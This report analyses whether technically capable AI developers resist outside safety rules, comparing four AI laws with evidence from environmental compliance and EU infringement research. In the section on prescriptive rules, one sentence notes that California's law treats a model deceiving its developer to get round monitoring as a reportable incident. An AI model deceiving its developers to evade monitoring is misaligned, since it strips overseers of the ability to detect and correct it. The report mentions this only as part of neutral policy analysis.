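# How technically capable organisations respond to AI safety rules imposed from outside

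## The rules AI developers face and the ways they can respond

Since August 2025 the European Union has applied legal duties to companies that build general-purpose AI models, the large systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. California, New York and Illinois have since passed safety laws for developers of the most powerful models. These governments are regulating organisations whose staff often understand the technology better than officials do. Do such organisations resist outside safety rules more than less capable ones do, or take them less seriously?

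There are reasons to expect technically capable AI developers to be easier to regulate than less capable ones. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities and employs a security team can meet much of a new safety law by documenting what it does, while a company with neither has to build both. According to the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the 2026 text that rewrote the state's AI safety law, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted frontier frameworks, which are published plans for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from their most capable models. On this view, most non-compliance should come from less capable organisations, and should happen because they are unable to follow the rules rather than unwilling.

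The same expertise can also help a company resist rules or comply only on paper. An engineer who can carry out a safety test can also argue to a legislator that the test is unworkable, in detail that few legislators can check. A company that knows what an inspector will look for can produce it without changing how it decides to release a model. It also knows things about its own risks and costs that its regulator does not. The two expectations, one about missed duties and the other about lobbying and paperwork, are compatible, since the firm with the best compliance record in its industry could also be the most effective opponent of the next bill.

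### Capacity, power and size

Technical capacity is the expertise, staff and equipment that let an organisation understand and meet a safety requirement. Bargaining power is the ability to change, delay or escape a rule. It often accompanies technical capacity, but it can also come from lawyers, political allies, local jobs or a credible threat to leave. Size is revenue, headcount or market value. Researchers tend to use size as a proxy for the other two because they can look it up.

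The fight over California's bill in 2025 shows why it shouldn't. An analysis for the California State Assembly listed Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, among the supporters. It listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and three more business associations as opposed unless the legislature amended the text. Business associations train no frontier models. They have bargaining power with almost no technical capacity in the sense used here, while Anthropic had plenty of capacity and put its weight behind the bill. Now add an imaginary start-up with a hundred excellent researchers, one very large model and hardly any sales, which has capacity without size. A study that ranked all of these by revenue and found the big ones more compliant could not tell whether expertise, lawyers or money explained it. (One bill shows only that the three things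 can come apart. It is no guide to how they usually go together.)

### What the four laws require

Legislators have mostly decided which developers to cover by revenue and training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. New York's amended RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds.

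The European Union sets a lower threshold and applies no revenue test. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* reports that the EU's AI Office treats a model as general-purpose above 10²³ operations if it can generate language, or images or video from text, and that the Act presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds.

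| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Article 53: all providers of general-purpose models (guideline figure 10²³ operations). Article 55: models with systemic risk (presumed above 10²⁵). No revenue threshold | All: technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content. Systemic risk: evaluation and adversarial testing, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity. The Code of Practice is one way to show compliance | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
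| California SB 53 | Frontier developers: above 10²⁶ operations. Large ones: also above $500 million revenue | All: transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large: frontier framework and summaries of risks from internal use | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same thresholds as California | As California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
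| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds as California | As New York. Large: also a yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, providers of open-source models need not supply the technical documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers may rely on a code of practice, such as the EU's voluntary Code of July 2025, to demonstrate compliance until the EU publishes a harmonised technical standard (European Commission, *Article 53*). A developer can decline the Code and still obey the Act, but if it follows neither a code nor a standard, it must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

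A developer whose best model took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train must meet all of the EU's systemic-risk duties but has no duties under the three state laws. A start-up above 10²⁶ operations with $50 million in revenue must publish transparency reports and report incidents in California, but the civil penalty in SB 53 applies only to *large* frontier developers. The New York law limits its main penalties in the same way and, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), so does the Illinois law. This will matter for comparisons of large and small developers under these statutes, because the two groups differ in the penalties they face as well as in what they can do.

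Penalties also differ in kind across the Atlantic. The fine in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* rises with the company. For a developer with €20 billion in turnover the ceiling is €600 million, whereas a repeat violation in New York or Illinois costs at most $3 million however rich the violator is. For a firm just over the $500 million line, a maximum California penalty comes to 0.2% of revenue. Violations can add up, but it would take a great many of them to close that gap. (New York's ceilings stood at $10 million and $30 million before the amendments, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.)

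In late 2026, only the EU and California regimes are fully in operation. Developers are still preparing for the New York and Illinois laws, so their conduct under those laws cannot yet be observed.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

A prescriptive rule states which measures a firm must take. The incident deadline in SB 53 is an example. A frontier developer that discovers a critical safety incident must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An official needs little expertise to check this, because it only involves comparing two dates. But the law defines incidents narrowly. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it leads to death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get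 round monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer with no incidents to report may therefore have safe models, poor detection or events that fell outside the definition.

A performance-based rule sets a required result and lets the organisation choose how to achieve it. The nearest example in these laws is the European duty to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity", as the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models* summarises it. The provider chooses the security measures, but the example is imperfect because "adequate" is not a numerical standard. A strict version might cap the yearly probability that an outsider steals a model's weights at, say, 1%, but it is hard to see how providers or regulators could measure that today. None of the four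 laws sets a numerical safety target like this.

The American laws rely mainly on management-based rules, which require a firm to write and follow its own plan for managing a risk. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a frontier framework covering ten topics, including how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what mitigations it then applies and how it secures unreleased weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The developer chooses the thresholds, but once it has published the framework, breaking it is a violation like any other. It may also revise the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

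Meeting a rule's reporting deadline takes some technical expertise but leaves a firm little room to be inventive in how it complies. A rule that has the firm write its own safety framework requires far more expertise, and the people best able to write a demanding framework are also best able to write one that will never constrain them.

### What a developer can do, and what an outsider can see

A developer under one of these laws can go beyond what the law requires, comply with it, comply only symbolically, contest it or withdraw a product. It may do several at once, for instance complying with a law while lobbying to weaken it.

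Going beyond the rule is easiest to recognise where the statute identifies optional steps. The phrase "encouraged, but not required" appears twice in SB 53, once for disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice and once for reporting incidents involving models below the frontier. An observer can count what a developer publishes beyond the statutory list, or how often it brings in outside evaluators. Another possible sign is a trial audit before Illinois makes audits compulsory, which Levi and colleagues advise firms to consider. It is harder to tell whether the law caused the behaviour. If a developer published a framework in 2024 and still has one in 2026, the law may have changed nothing.

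Ordinary compliance leaves dated documents: a framework that covers all ten topics, a transparency report published no later than the model, and an incident report filed on time. Much of this is public, but incident reports are not. California will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them from January 2027, New York from January 2028 and Illinois by January 2029, so outsiders will not be able to tell which company reported what. The records also don't show why a developer missed a duty, such as a 72-hour reporting deadline. The staff of a weak developer may not have understood what had happened, or somebody at a strong one may have decided to wait.

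Symbolic compliance means adopting the documents and offices that a rule asks for without changing the conduct it is meant to change. To detect it, an observer needs records of both the paperwork and the decisions. Suppose a developer's framework forbids releasing models above some capability level, a new model reaches that level, and the developer raises the limit a week before launch. This appears lawful under the text of SB 53 if the developer publishes an honest justification in time. Comparing the dates of framework revisions with the dates of releases would reveal such cases, though some revisions will be sincere, since tests improve and early thresholds were partly guesswork. Reports from employees could help distinguish sincere revisions from symbolic ones. California's attorney general will publish aggregated information about whistleblower reports each year from January 2027.

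Illinois goes furthest by requiring independent audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. The auditor gets access to unredacted material and must assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer pays the auditor but cannot tie the fee to the findings, and neither may hold a financial interest in the other. An audit ought to reveal whether a developer follows its framework, but it may well miss that the framework is too easy to comply with, because the report is not required to cover whether the developer set its thresholds low enough.

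In this report, resistance mainly means contesting a rule, or opposing it openly, for example by lobbying against it, refusing to sign, suing, delaying or withholding information. Most of this opposition leaves a public record in lobbying registers, court filings, lists of signatories and bill analyses, but the record is incomplete. A company can oppose a bill through its trade association and say nothing under its own name, and according to the Assembly's analysis of SB 53, some groups might not have had time to update their positions after late amendments. The information that developers withhold is the hardest part to count.

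Withdrawal shows up in regional release dates and in models or features that a company offers in one market but not another. Developers seem more likely to withdraw from Europe than from a single American state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws already form a de facto national standard, because developers operate their models in those states and nationwide. It is difficult to tell why a product is missing from a market, since translation costs, privacy law or a shortage of computing power can also delay a launch.

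None of these responses shows ownership, the degree to which the people bound by a rule treat its aim as their own and would pursue it unwatched. A developer that cares about catastrophic risk may still sue over a rule it thinks useless, and one that doesn't care may file every document on time. The best evidence of ownership comes from periods when nobody can punish neglect, and Europe has just had something close to one. The duties on the most advanced models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained its enforcement powers only a year later. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* reports that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it. However, everyone knew when fines would begin, so conduct in that year reflects preparation for enforcement as well as conviction.

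## Whether large and capable firms comply more: evidence from other industries

American environmental agencies have decades of records on which factories broke pollution rules, how often officials visited them and who owned them. Researchers can use these records to check whether large firms comply more than small ones, and whether expertise is the reason. No comparable records exist yet for AI developers, though a paper mill is a poor substitute for an AI laboratory.

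### Compliance costs and expected penalties

Economists usually start by assuming that a firm complies only as far as doing so saves it money. *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) sets out such a model and tests it on American paper mills. Besides its ordinary costs, a regulated mill pays for compliance (equipment, staff, managers' attention) and faces an expected penalty, which is the penalty for a violation multiplied by the chance that officials find one. The penalty can include lost customers as well as fines. The mill increases its compliance, which lowers the expected penalty, until the next step would cost as much as it saves.

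In this model, technical capacity lowers the cost of compliance, because good engineers can find less expensive ways to meet the same rule. Bargaining power lowers the expected penalty, because a firm with good lawyers or political friends can shrink a fine, delay a case or persuade officials to overlook a violation. Gray and Shadbegian mention both advantages, noting that a large firm learns what the rules require at lower cost and may be better placed to lobby regulators for its plants. Lower compliance costs should make such a firm comply more, but a smaller expected penalty should make it comply less.

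A simple example shows how this can play out. Suppose a firm chooses a level of compliance c between 0 (ignoring the rule) and 1 (obeying it fully). Compliance costs it kc²/2, so a higher k means that compliance is more expensive. Its expected penalty is E(1 − c), where E is what it would expect to pay for ignoring the rule completely. The firm minimises

kc²/2 + E(1 − c)

The derivative with respect to c is kc − E. Setting this to zero gives c = E/k, with a maximum of 1.

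| Firm | k | E | Compliance (c) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, cannot contest the penalty | 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 4.2 |
| Weak, can contest it | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| Capable, cannot contest it | 5 | 6 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Capable, can contest it | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

A capable firm with no bargaining power complies fully. If it can contest the expected penalty and reduce it from 6 to 2, its compliance falls to 0.4. A weak firm without bargaining power complies at 0.6, even though compliance costs it twice as much. The capable firm complies less than the weak firm if it can cut its expected penalty (E) by more than half, to below 3.

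The last column has a less obvious implication. Contesting the penalty saves the weak firm 2.4 and the capable firm only 0.9, because the capable firm could have complied cheaply anyway. So capable firms have *less* reason to fight a rule, and we should expect them to fight harder only if fighting is also much cheaper for them. An AI developer that already runs the tests a bill would require has little to gain from killing the bill. (The numbers are invented, of course. They show that the model alone can't settle whether capable firms comply more.)

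The model also struggles to explain why most firms seem to comply even though inspectors are few and fines are limited. Gray and Shadbegian describe one answer from the economist Winston Harrington, who showed in 1988 that a regulator can concentrate on firms with bad records and inspect those with good ones only rarely. A violation then brings years of scrutiny as well as a fine, which makes E much larger than it looks. But this is probably only part of the explanation. *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance*, a survey of research on pollution, tax and safety rules, concludes that deterrence has important effects but cannot fully explain how firms behave.

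### Large plants and large owners

Gray and Shadbegian followed 116 American pulp and paper mills, which accounted for about 60% of the industry's shipments, from 1979 to 1990. They combined confidential census data on each plant with financial data on its owner and air pollution compliance records from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They counted a mill as compliant in a given year only if it complied in all four quarters, which was true of 76% of their observations.

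They then estimated how each characteristic changed the odds of compliance, holding the others constant. In the table below, a negative coefficient means lower odds of compliance, and a t-statistic above about 2 or below about -2 means the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Plant makes its own pulp | −0.912 | −4.73 |
| Plant size (log of shipments) | −0.365 | −2.81 |
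| Owner's employment (log) | 0.120 | 1.01 |
| Owner's number of paper mills (log) | 0.052 | 0.42 |
| Owner's profit rate | 2.468 | 0.97 |

Large plants complied less often, and the size of the company that owned them made no detectable difference. Mills that made pulp, a much dirtier process than making paper, were 17 percentage points less likely to comply. Gray and Shadbegian put the effect of doubling a plant's size at a 6-point fall in compliance. (Their coefficients imply nearer 4 or 5 points if they used natural logarithms, as economists usually do.)

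Owner size may still affect compliance. A rough 95% interval around the employment coefficient runs from about a 2-point fall to a 6-point rise in compliance when the owner's workforce grows 2.7 times, so a moderate benefit from having a large owner could easily have gone undetected. The plant-size effect disappeared when each mill was compared only with itself over time (0.011, with a t-statistic of 0.12). This was a weak test because mills changed size so little over the period, but it leaves open the possibility that large mills differed from small ones in some other way that explains the result.

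Gray and Shadbegian suggest that large plants comply less because they have more places where something can go wrong. Suppose each piece of equipment has a 2% chance of causing a violation in a given year. A plant with five pieces has a 10% chance of at least one violation, and a plant with twenty has a 33% chance, even if their staff are equally skilled and careful. Large mills also attracted more enforcement (the correlation between size and enforcement was 0.37), so officials had more chances to notice a fault. The same problem will affect comparisons of AI developers. A company with twenty models in use will probably have more incidents to report than a start-up with one, but the difference would be weak evidence of its competence or attitude.

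Mills that broke water pollution or workplace safety rules were also more likely to break air pollution rules. A mill with a perfect record on water pollution had an expected rate of air compliance 11 percentage points higher than one that was always in violation, and the equivalent gap for workplace safety was 14 points. Gray and Shadbegian suggest that some plants may have a "culture of compliance". That is plausible, but an underfunded plant with poor engineers would also tend to break several kinds of rule, so this pattern doesn't show whether managers were unwilling or unable to comply.

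### How the plants of large firms reacted to enforcement

Measuring how firms react to inspections is difficult because inspectors go where they expect to find violations. In the raw data, mills that faced more enforcement complied less, with a correlation of about −0.3. Gray and Shadbegian first tried to avoid this problem by using enforcement from two years earlier, but the coefficient stayed negative (−0.291), presumably because the same mills had compliance problems for years.

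They then predicted how much enforcement each mill would face from factors its managers did not control: the state, the year and how often the state's members of Congress voted for environmental laws. With this measure, an extra inspection raised the chance of compliance by roughly 10 percentage points (coefficient 0.551, t-statistic 1.85). This estimate is reliable only if the states differed in no other way that affects compliance, which is questionable, since a state that inspects more may also write stricter permits. The predictions also explained only a small part of the variation in enforcement. Still, the direction of the effect matches the wider literature reviewed in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011), in which enforcement reduced both violations and emissions.

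Here the size of the owner did matter. Gray and Shadbegian separated inspections from other enforcement actions, such as notices of violation, penalties and phone calls, and let the effect of each vary with the owner's employment. The estimated effect was 1.311 − 0.445 × log employment for inspections and −0.713 + 0.488 × log employment for other actions. As the owner's employment increases, the estimated effect of inspections goes from positive to negative, while that of other actions goes from negative to positive.

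| Owner's log employment | Effect of inspections | Effect of other actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| 2.5 (about the average) | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| 3.0 | −0.02 | 0.75 |

Mills with small owners reacted to inspections but hardly at all to other enforcement actions, while mills with large owners reacted to the other actions but hardly at all to inspections. The pattern was the same when owner size was measured by number of paper mills instead of number of employees. Large firms' stronger reaction to other actions is the more reliable finding (t-statistic 3.89). Their weaker reaction to inspections was significant only in the model where the effects of both kinds of enforcement could vary with size. When only the effect of inspections could vary, the difference was close to zero (−0.062, t-statistic −0.37).

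Gray and Shadbegian suggest that large firms have staff who prepare for routine inspections, so visits rarely surprise them. When officials take further action, a large firm can send money and experts to the plant in trouble, and it has more to fear from bad publicity. This fits poorly with the idea that large firms use their bargaining power to escape the rules. Lawyers can do more about a notice of violation than about a routine visit, so firms that relied on lawyers should have reacted least to notices and penalties. Some large firms may have negotiated their way back to a compliant status without fixing much, which a yes-or-no compliance record would not show.

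A later study, *Corporate Political Connections and Favorable Environmental Regulatory Enforcement*, tested political influence more directly by using close elections to compare firms with and without connections to politicians. Luck decides much of a close election, so the two groups of firms should otherwise be similar. The EPA investigated both equally often, but the connected firms faced less enforcement and lower penalties, especially when their politicians could influence the officials involved. This is the fall in E from the worked example. The example also predicts that these firms will pollute more, but the study found no difference in emissions. Perhaps the penalties were too small for reducing them to matter, or the firms had other reasons to control pollution. A firm that gets lenient treatment from a regulator may still be complying with the rule.

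### What managers gave as their reasons

Interviews offer some clues about those other reasons. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) interviewed managers at 17 electroplating firms, which coat metal parts, and 17 chemical companies in Washington State and Ohio. The electroplaters had between 1 and 117 employees. The chemical companies had between 20 and 67,000, and the researchers classed those with fewer than 1,000 as small or medium-sized.

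Small firms worried much more about punishment. Among the electroplaters, 90% thought that fines and prison sentences were a powerful motivator in their industry, and 60% believed that a firm had to comply or close. Of the seven chemical companies that thought such penalties changed behaviour, six were small or medium-sized. Few of the smaller firms seem to have weighed costs against risks as the model assumes. They took it for granted they would be caught eventually and that the penalty could ruin them.

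A manager at one of the smaller chemical companies attributed the difference to bargaining power. He said a big fine could put his firm out of business, whereas at a large company "their legal department could stall the legal action for years". This was a competitor's view, and the study doesn't show that any large firm did this. But most of the large chemical companies said that fines had little effect on them and that they went well beyond what the law required.

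They gave several reasons for doing so. Publicity was the most important, because a violation could upset customers and turn neighbours against a plant, and hostile neighbours could block its permits to expand. The researchers call this dependence on public tolerance a "social license". A fine too small to affect a company's accounts could therefore still damage the company. Large companies also looked for ways to make compliance cheaper. One developed a cleaner process to meet California's standards, found that it was more efficient and introduced it at plants in states that didn't require it. Another had adopted its industry's voluntary safety programme and often found that it already complied with new rules.

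In the model, large firms had a lower k, and their E came mostly from reputational damage, which a legal department can do little about. This might also be true of AI developers with well-known products and nervous business customers. It is less likely to be true of a developer the public has never heard of, however skilled its staff. The chemical industry also had particular reasons to fear the public. Managers mentioned the 1984 disaster at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people, and the toxic waste dump at Love Canal in New York State. Electroplaters had no equivalent, and most thought they were too small for activists to notice.

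These findings all depend on what managers chose to tell the researchers. Fewer than half of the eligible firms took part, and managers with something to hide had good reason to refuse. Gunningham and colleagues also had no emissions data to check whether the companies that claimed to go beyond the law did so.

The same researchers did have such data in an earlier study of 14 pulp mills. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) compared water pollution in 1998 and 1999 at mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and two American states. The mills were generally within their legal limits. At the nine mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permits, organic pollution averaged 38% of the permitted amount. The study therefore mainly explains why some firms go further beyond the law than others.

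The size of the parent company explained almost none of this. Its correlations with the three types of pollution were −0.09, 0.13 and 0.02. Management style predicted pollution much more strongly, with correlations of 0.76, 0.66 and 0.57. Before analysing the emissions data, the researchers had used their interviews to sort the mills by management style, from "Reluctant Compliers" to "True Believers". True Believers discharged an average of 1,288 kg of organic pollution per day, compared with 4,726 kg for Reluctant Compliers, though the second figure came from a single mill.

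The measure of management style includes both attitude and capacity, so this result does not show that attitude matters more. The researchers rated mills on their managers' attitudes and also on whether they audited themselves, trained their employees and searched for technical improvements, all of which take expertise. Mills whose parent companies had earned more in the early 1990s tended to have better equipment and lower discharges of two of the three pollutants by the end of the decade. They also tended to have more ambitious managers. Fourteen mills are too few to separate the effects of attitude, expertise and money statistically.

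Two mills in the same American state show that a richer owner doesn't guarantee a cleaner plant. One had the smaller parent company and stood on a city waterfront, in view of office workers and several environmental groups. When its waste pipe burst, its environmental manager phoned the regulators and the local community himself. The other was the main employer in a remote town and had a larger parent with healthy profits. It discharged more than three times as much organic pollution, even after the researchers adjusted for its older, dirtier technology.

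### Separating ability from willingness

Size is a poor proxy for capacity, which is a problem for all of these studies. Gray and Shadbegian acknowledge that they could not measure the strength of a company's environmental programme, which is what "capacity" should mean in their setting.

*Stimulating Regulatory Compliance and Ethical Behavior of Organizations*, by Ishwardat, van Steenbergen and colleagues, sorts the findings of 35 studies into capability, opportunity and motivation in an attempt to separate ability from willingness. Five of six studies linked knowledge of the rules and their enforcement to more compliance. All eight studies of personal beliefs and commitments, such as a felt duty to obey the law, linked them to better behaviour. Only two studies covered practical skill, which is closest to technical capacity. In one of these, homebuilders' total experience did not predict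 compliance, but the number of homes they had built in the past two years did.

The review also covers eight studies of size. By its count, larger organisations were less likely to comply in five, more likely in two and no different in one. I would not treat this as strong evidence that large firms comply less. As examples of the five, Ishwardat and colleagues give two studies in which enforcement or assistance had *less effect* on large organisations. A firm can react weakly to inspections because it already complies, and the evidence from paper mills shows that an owner's size can change a plant's reaction to enforcement without changing its overall compliance. The review is also not independent of the research above, because the one study with no size effect is the comparison of 14 pulp mills, and one of the two in which large firms complied more is a survey by the same team. The review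 was not based on a systematic literature search, and 34 of its 35 studies covered only Western countries.

The effect of ability is easier to see in research on small businesses. Winter and May (2001), in *Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, tested Danish farmers' awareness of the rules and capacity to comply separately from their motives. Awareness played a critical role in compliance, and a sense of duty and the opinion of others mattered as much as calculations of cost and penalty. Ignorance of the rules plausibly explains many violations by farmers, but it would explain far fewer by a frontier AI developer, whose policy staff may have commented on drafts of the law.

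Firms with similar abilities, facing similar penalties, can still behave differently. Lee, in *Why did they comply while others did not?*, compared small dry cleaners in Massachusetts and southern California. The rules were equally strict, the formal sanctions were equally severe and the owners had similar backgrounds, but compliance rose suddenly only in Massachusetts. Lee attributes the difference to relations between the cleaners and their regulators, with trade associations steering how firms responded. The study compares only two places, so other differences between them could be responsible. But if Lee is right, an industry association can raise its members' compliance as well as lobby for them.

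None of these studies measures ownership. Adding it to the model shows why it can't be inferred from compliance records. Suppose a firm also places a value b on compliance for its own sake, so that it chooses c = (E + b)/k. With k = 10, a firm with E = 6 and b = 0 and a firm with E = 3 and b = 3 both comply at 0.6, so an inspector would see no difference between them. If enforcement stopped, the first firm's compliance would fall to 0 and the second's to 0.3.

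Gunningham and colleagues asked managers to imagine this. Most electroplaters said they would keep running the treatment systems they already had, and most chemical companies expected the same of their industry. They were less sure about new investment. One electroplater hoped his firm would be sensible, but admitted he would look at what other firms were doing before writing a cheque for $80,000 or $90,000.

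## Capable states and national institutes under outside rules

The studies of factories could not separate a firm's expertise from its influence, because both tend to grow with size. They are easier to separate for governments. A European Union member state gets its power from its votes and its economy, while its capacity depends on how well its civil service works. Italy has far more votes than Denmark but a much less efficient administration, and both must carry out the same European laws.

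*Recalcitrance, Inefficiency, and Support for European Integration* (Börzel, Dudziak and colleagues, 2007) analysed more than 6,300 violations of European law between 1978 and 1999. Politically powerful states were the most likely to violate it, and small countries with highly efficient bureaucracies complied best. Capacity also mattered among powerful states. The UK and Germany complied much better than France and Italy, which had similar political power but less efficient and more corrupt administrations. A later journal article, *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010), reaches the same conclusion by comparing the UK with Italy.

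### Measuring violations, power and capacity

The European Commission takes action against governments in stages. It begins with a letter whose contents stay confidential. If the reply does not satisfy it, the Commission issues a "reasoned opinion", which sets out how it thinks the government has broken the law. It can then refer the case to the European Court of Justice. If the government loses and still doesn't comply, the Commission can go back to the Court and ask for a fine.

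A companion paper by Börzel, Hofmann and Panke (2009), *Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments*, follows the cases against the 12 oldest member states through these stages.

| Stage reached, 1978–1999 | Cases | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned opinion | 5,285 | – |
| First referral to the Court | 1,646 | 31% |
| Judgment | 808 | 49% |
| Second referral | 115 | 14% |

The Court ruled against the government 19 times out of 20, but it imposed fines in fewer than a dozen cases. Italy, France, Belgium and Greece received 49.4% of the reasoned opinions and 67.3% of the second referrals.

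The researchers measured a country's power by the size of its economy and by the Shapley–Shubik index, which shows how often its votes would decide the outcome when governments vote on EU laws. For example, three countries might have 3, 2 and 1 votes, with 4 needed to pass a law. They can join a coalition one at a time in six possible orders, and the index is the share of those orders in which a country's votes first bring the total to 4 or more. The largest country does this in four of the six orders and the others in one each. The largest therefore has two-thirds of the power with half the votes, while the middle country has the same power as the smallest, although it has twice as many votes.

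They measured capacity by income per head and an index of bureaucratic efficiency. The index has three parts: whether civil servants' pay depends on performance, whether they lack permanent tenure and whether the government advertises vacancies publicly. It is only a loose measure of technical capacity, because it covers how a government runs its administration and not whether officials understand water chemistry or banking.

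The table below gives the estimated effects on the relative number of cases that reached each stage, based on 233 yearly observations of countries. Each t-statistic is the published coefficient divided by its standard error.

| Stage | Voting power | Bureaucratic efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First referral | 0.0134 (t = 3.3) | −0.1152 (t = −2.9) |
| Judgment | 0.0057 (t = 1.5) | −0.0469 (t = −2.0) |
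| Second referral | 0.0009 (t = 2.3) | −0.0064 (t = −1.4) |

More powerful states had more cases at every stage, and more efficient ones had fewer. If the voting index is in percentage points, as the size of the coefficients suggests, a country that is pivotal 13% of the time would score 0.12 higher on first referrals than one that is pivotal 4% of the time. An extra point on the efficiency index goes with a score lower by about the same amount. Income per head made no detectable difference.

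Relative to the number of cases, voting power and efficiency mattered about as much at the end of the procedure as at the beginning. Their coefficients shrink mostly because there are fewer cases. Between the first and second referrals, the number of cases fell by 93%, the voting power coefficient by 93% and the efficiency coefficient by 94%. The later estimates are less certain, though, and the model explains only 12% of the variation in second referrals, compared with 43% for first referrals.

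### Which states settle and which hold out

A country with many violations will tend to have many cases at every later stage too, so these results don't show which countries hold out longest. Measuring that requires the share of cases that continue from one stage to the next.

Efficient administrations settled early. One extra point of efficiency lowered the share of reasoned opinions that went to court by 9.5 percentage points. Börzel and colleagues also analysed 5,181 cases individually, and their coefficient of −0.27 implies a similar effect, in which one extra point would reduce the referral rate from its average of 31% to about 22%. After the first referral, efficiency no longer had a clear effect on whether a case continued, possibly because even a weak administration can concentrate its staff on the few cases before the Court.

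The evidence that powerful states hold out is much weaker than the evidence that efficient states settle early. Voting power had no significant effect at any stage on the share of cases that continued, but states with larger economies took more stages to settle, and more of their judgments led to a second referral. In the simplest analysis of how long cases lasted, neither voting power nor efficiency had a significant effect. Both had significant effects when the analysis let them interact, and each extra point of voting power then made a case about 2% less likely to end on any given day. The researchers conclude that power lets states hold out through long proceedings, which is plausible.

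A powerful state might be undeterred by the penalties, in which case its disputes should go further through the courts. Or it might deter the Commission from pressing its case, in which case its disputes should stall at an early stage. When Börzel and colleagues counted the stages disputes went through, they found some support for the first possibility and none for the second. The length of cases can't distinguish between them, because both would make disputes last longer.

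Germany shows that a capable organisation can still be slow. Its cases lasted 2 years on average, compared with 2.1 in Italy and 1.1 in Portugal. Many bodies in Germany can block or delay a law, and countries with more of these "veto players" tended to take longer to settle. A large AI company might be slow for the same reason if its legal, security and product teams must all approve a change.

For first referrals, the effect of voting power was smaller in states with efficient administrations. With both measures centred on their averages, one extra point of efficiency reduces the effect of power by about a third, from 0.0127 to 0.0084. The authors' explanation, which matches the worked example of firms in the previous section, is that a state that can comply easily has less reason to use its power to avoid complying. But they found no such pattern for judgments, the number of stages or the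 length of cases, so this is only weak evidence that capacity reduces resistance.

### What the 2021 book changes

In *Why Noncompliance*, Börzel (2021) extends the data to 13,367 cases from 1978 to 2017 and adds a third factor, politicisation, which is how much the costs of complying with a law cause political conflict at home. She also distinguishes between negotiating a law and applying it, because a state that negotiates a law it likes will find it easier to obey.

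The new factor is meant to explain why countries whose citizens distrust the EU, such as Denmark and the UK, comply better than enthusiastic ones such as Italy. Börzel argues that a government with a hostile public can credibly tell other governments that it won't be able to carry out an expensive law, so it wins concessions and then has less to resist. Finke points out in a review titled *Why Noncompliance?* that, surprisingly, voting power in Börzel's results seems to matter only when governments have to apply a law, not when they vote on it.

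Finke finds the three factors hard to tell apart at times. The good record of sceptical countries also has other possible explanations. The 2009 paper had treated the link between public support for the EU and violations as spurious. People in countries with weak administrations may look to the EU for what their own governments don't provide, so low capacity would produce both the enthusiasm and the violations. Börzel also acknowledges that the Commission may hesitate to prosecute sceptical countries for fear of increasing hostility to the EU. In that case, part of their good record would reflect lenient treatment.

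### What the Commission chose to pursue

That problem affects the whole dataset. The Commission can't detect every violation and doesn't pursue all those it finds. Börzel (2001) herself wrote that no data measure the actual level of non-compliance in the member states.

In the book she defends the records as the best available. In 2007 she surveyed legal experts at the 15 older member states' missions in Brussels. Fourteen replied, and more than two-thirds saw no systematic bias against particular countries. They named France, Greece and Italy as the worst offenders and Denmark, Finland and Sweden as the best compliers, which matched the Commission's figures. This is reassuring, although the experts probably knew those figures. (The original data came from the Commission under an unusual deal. Börzel had found that its published totals didn't match its lists of individual cases, and officials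 gave her their database on condition that she not use her own count.)

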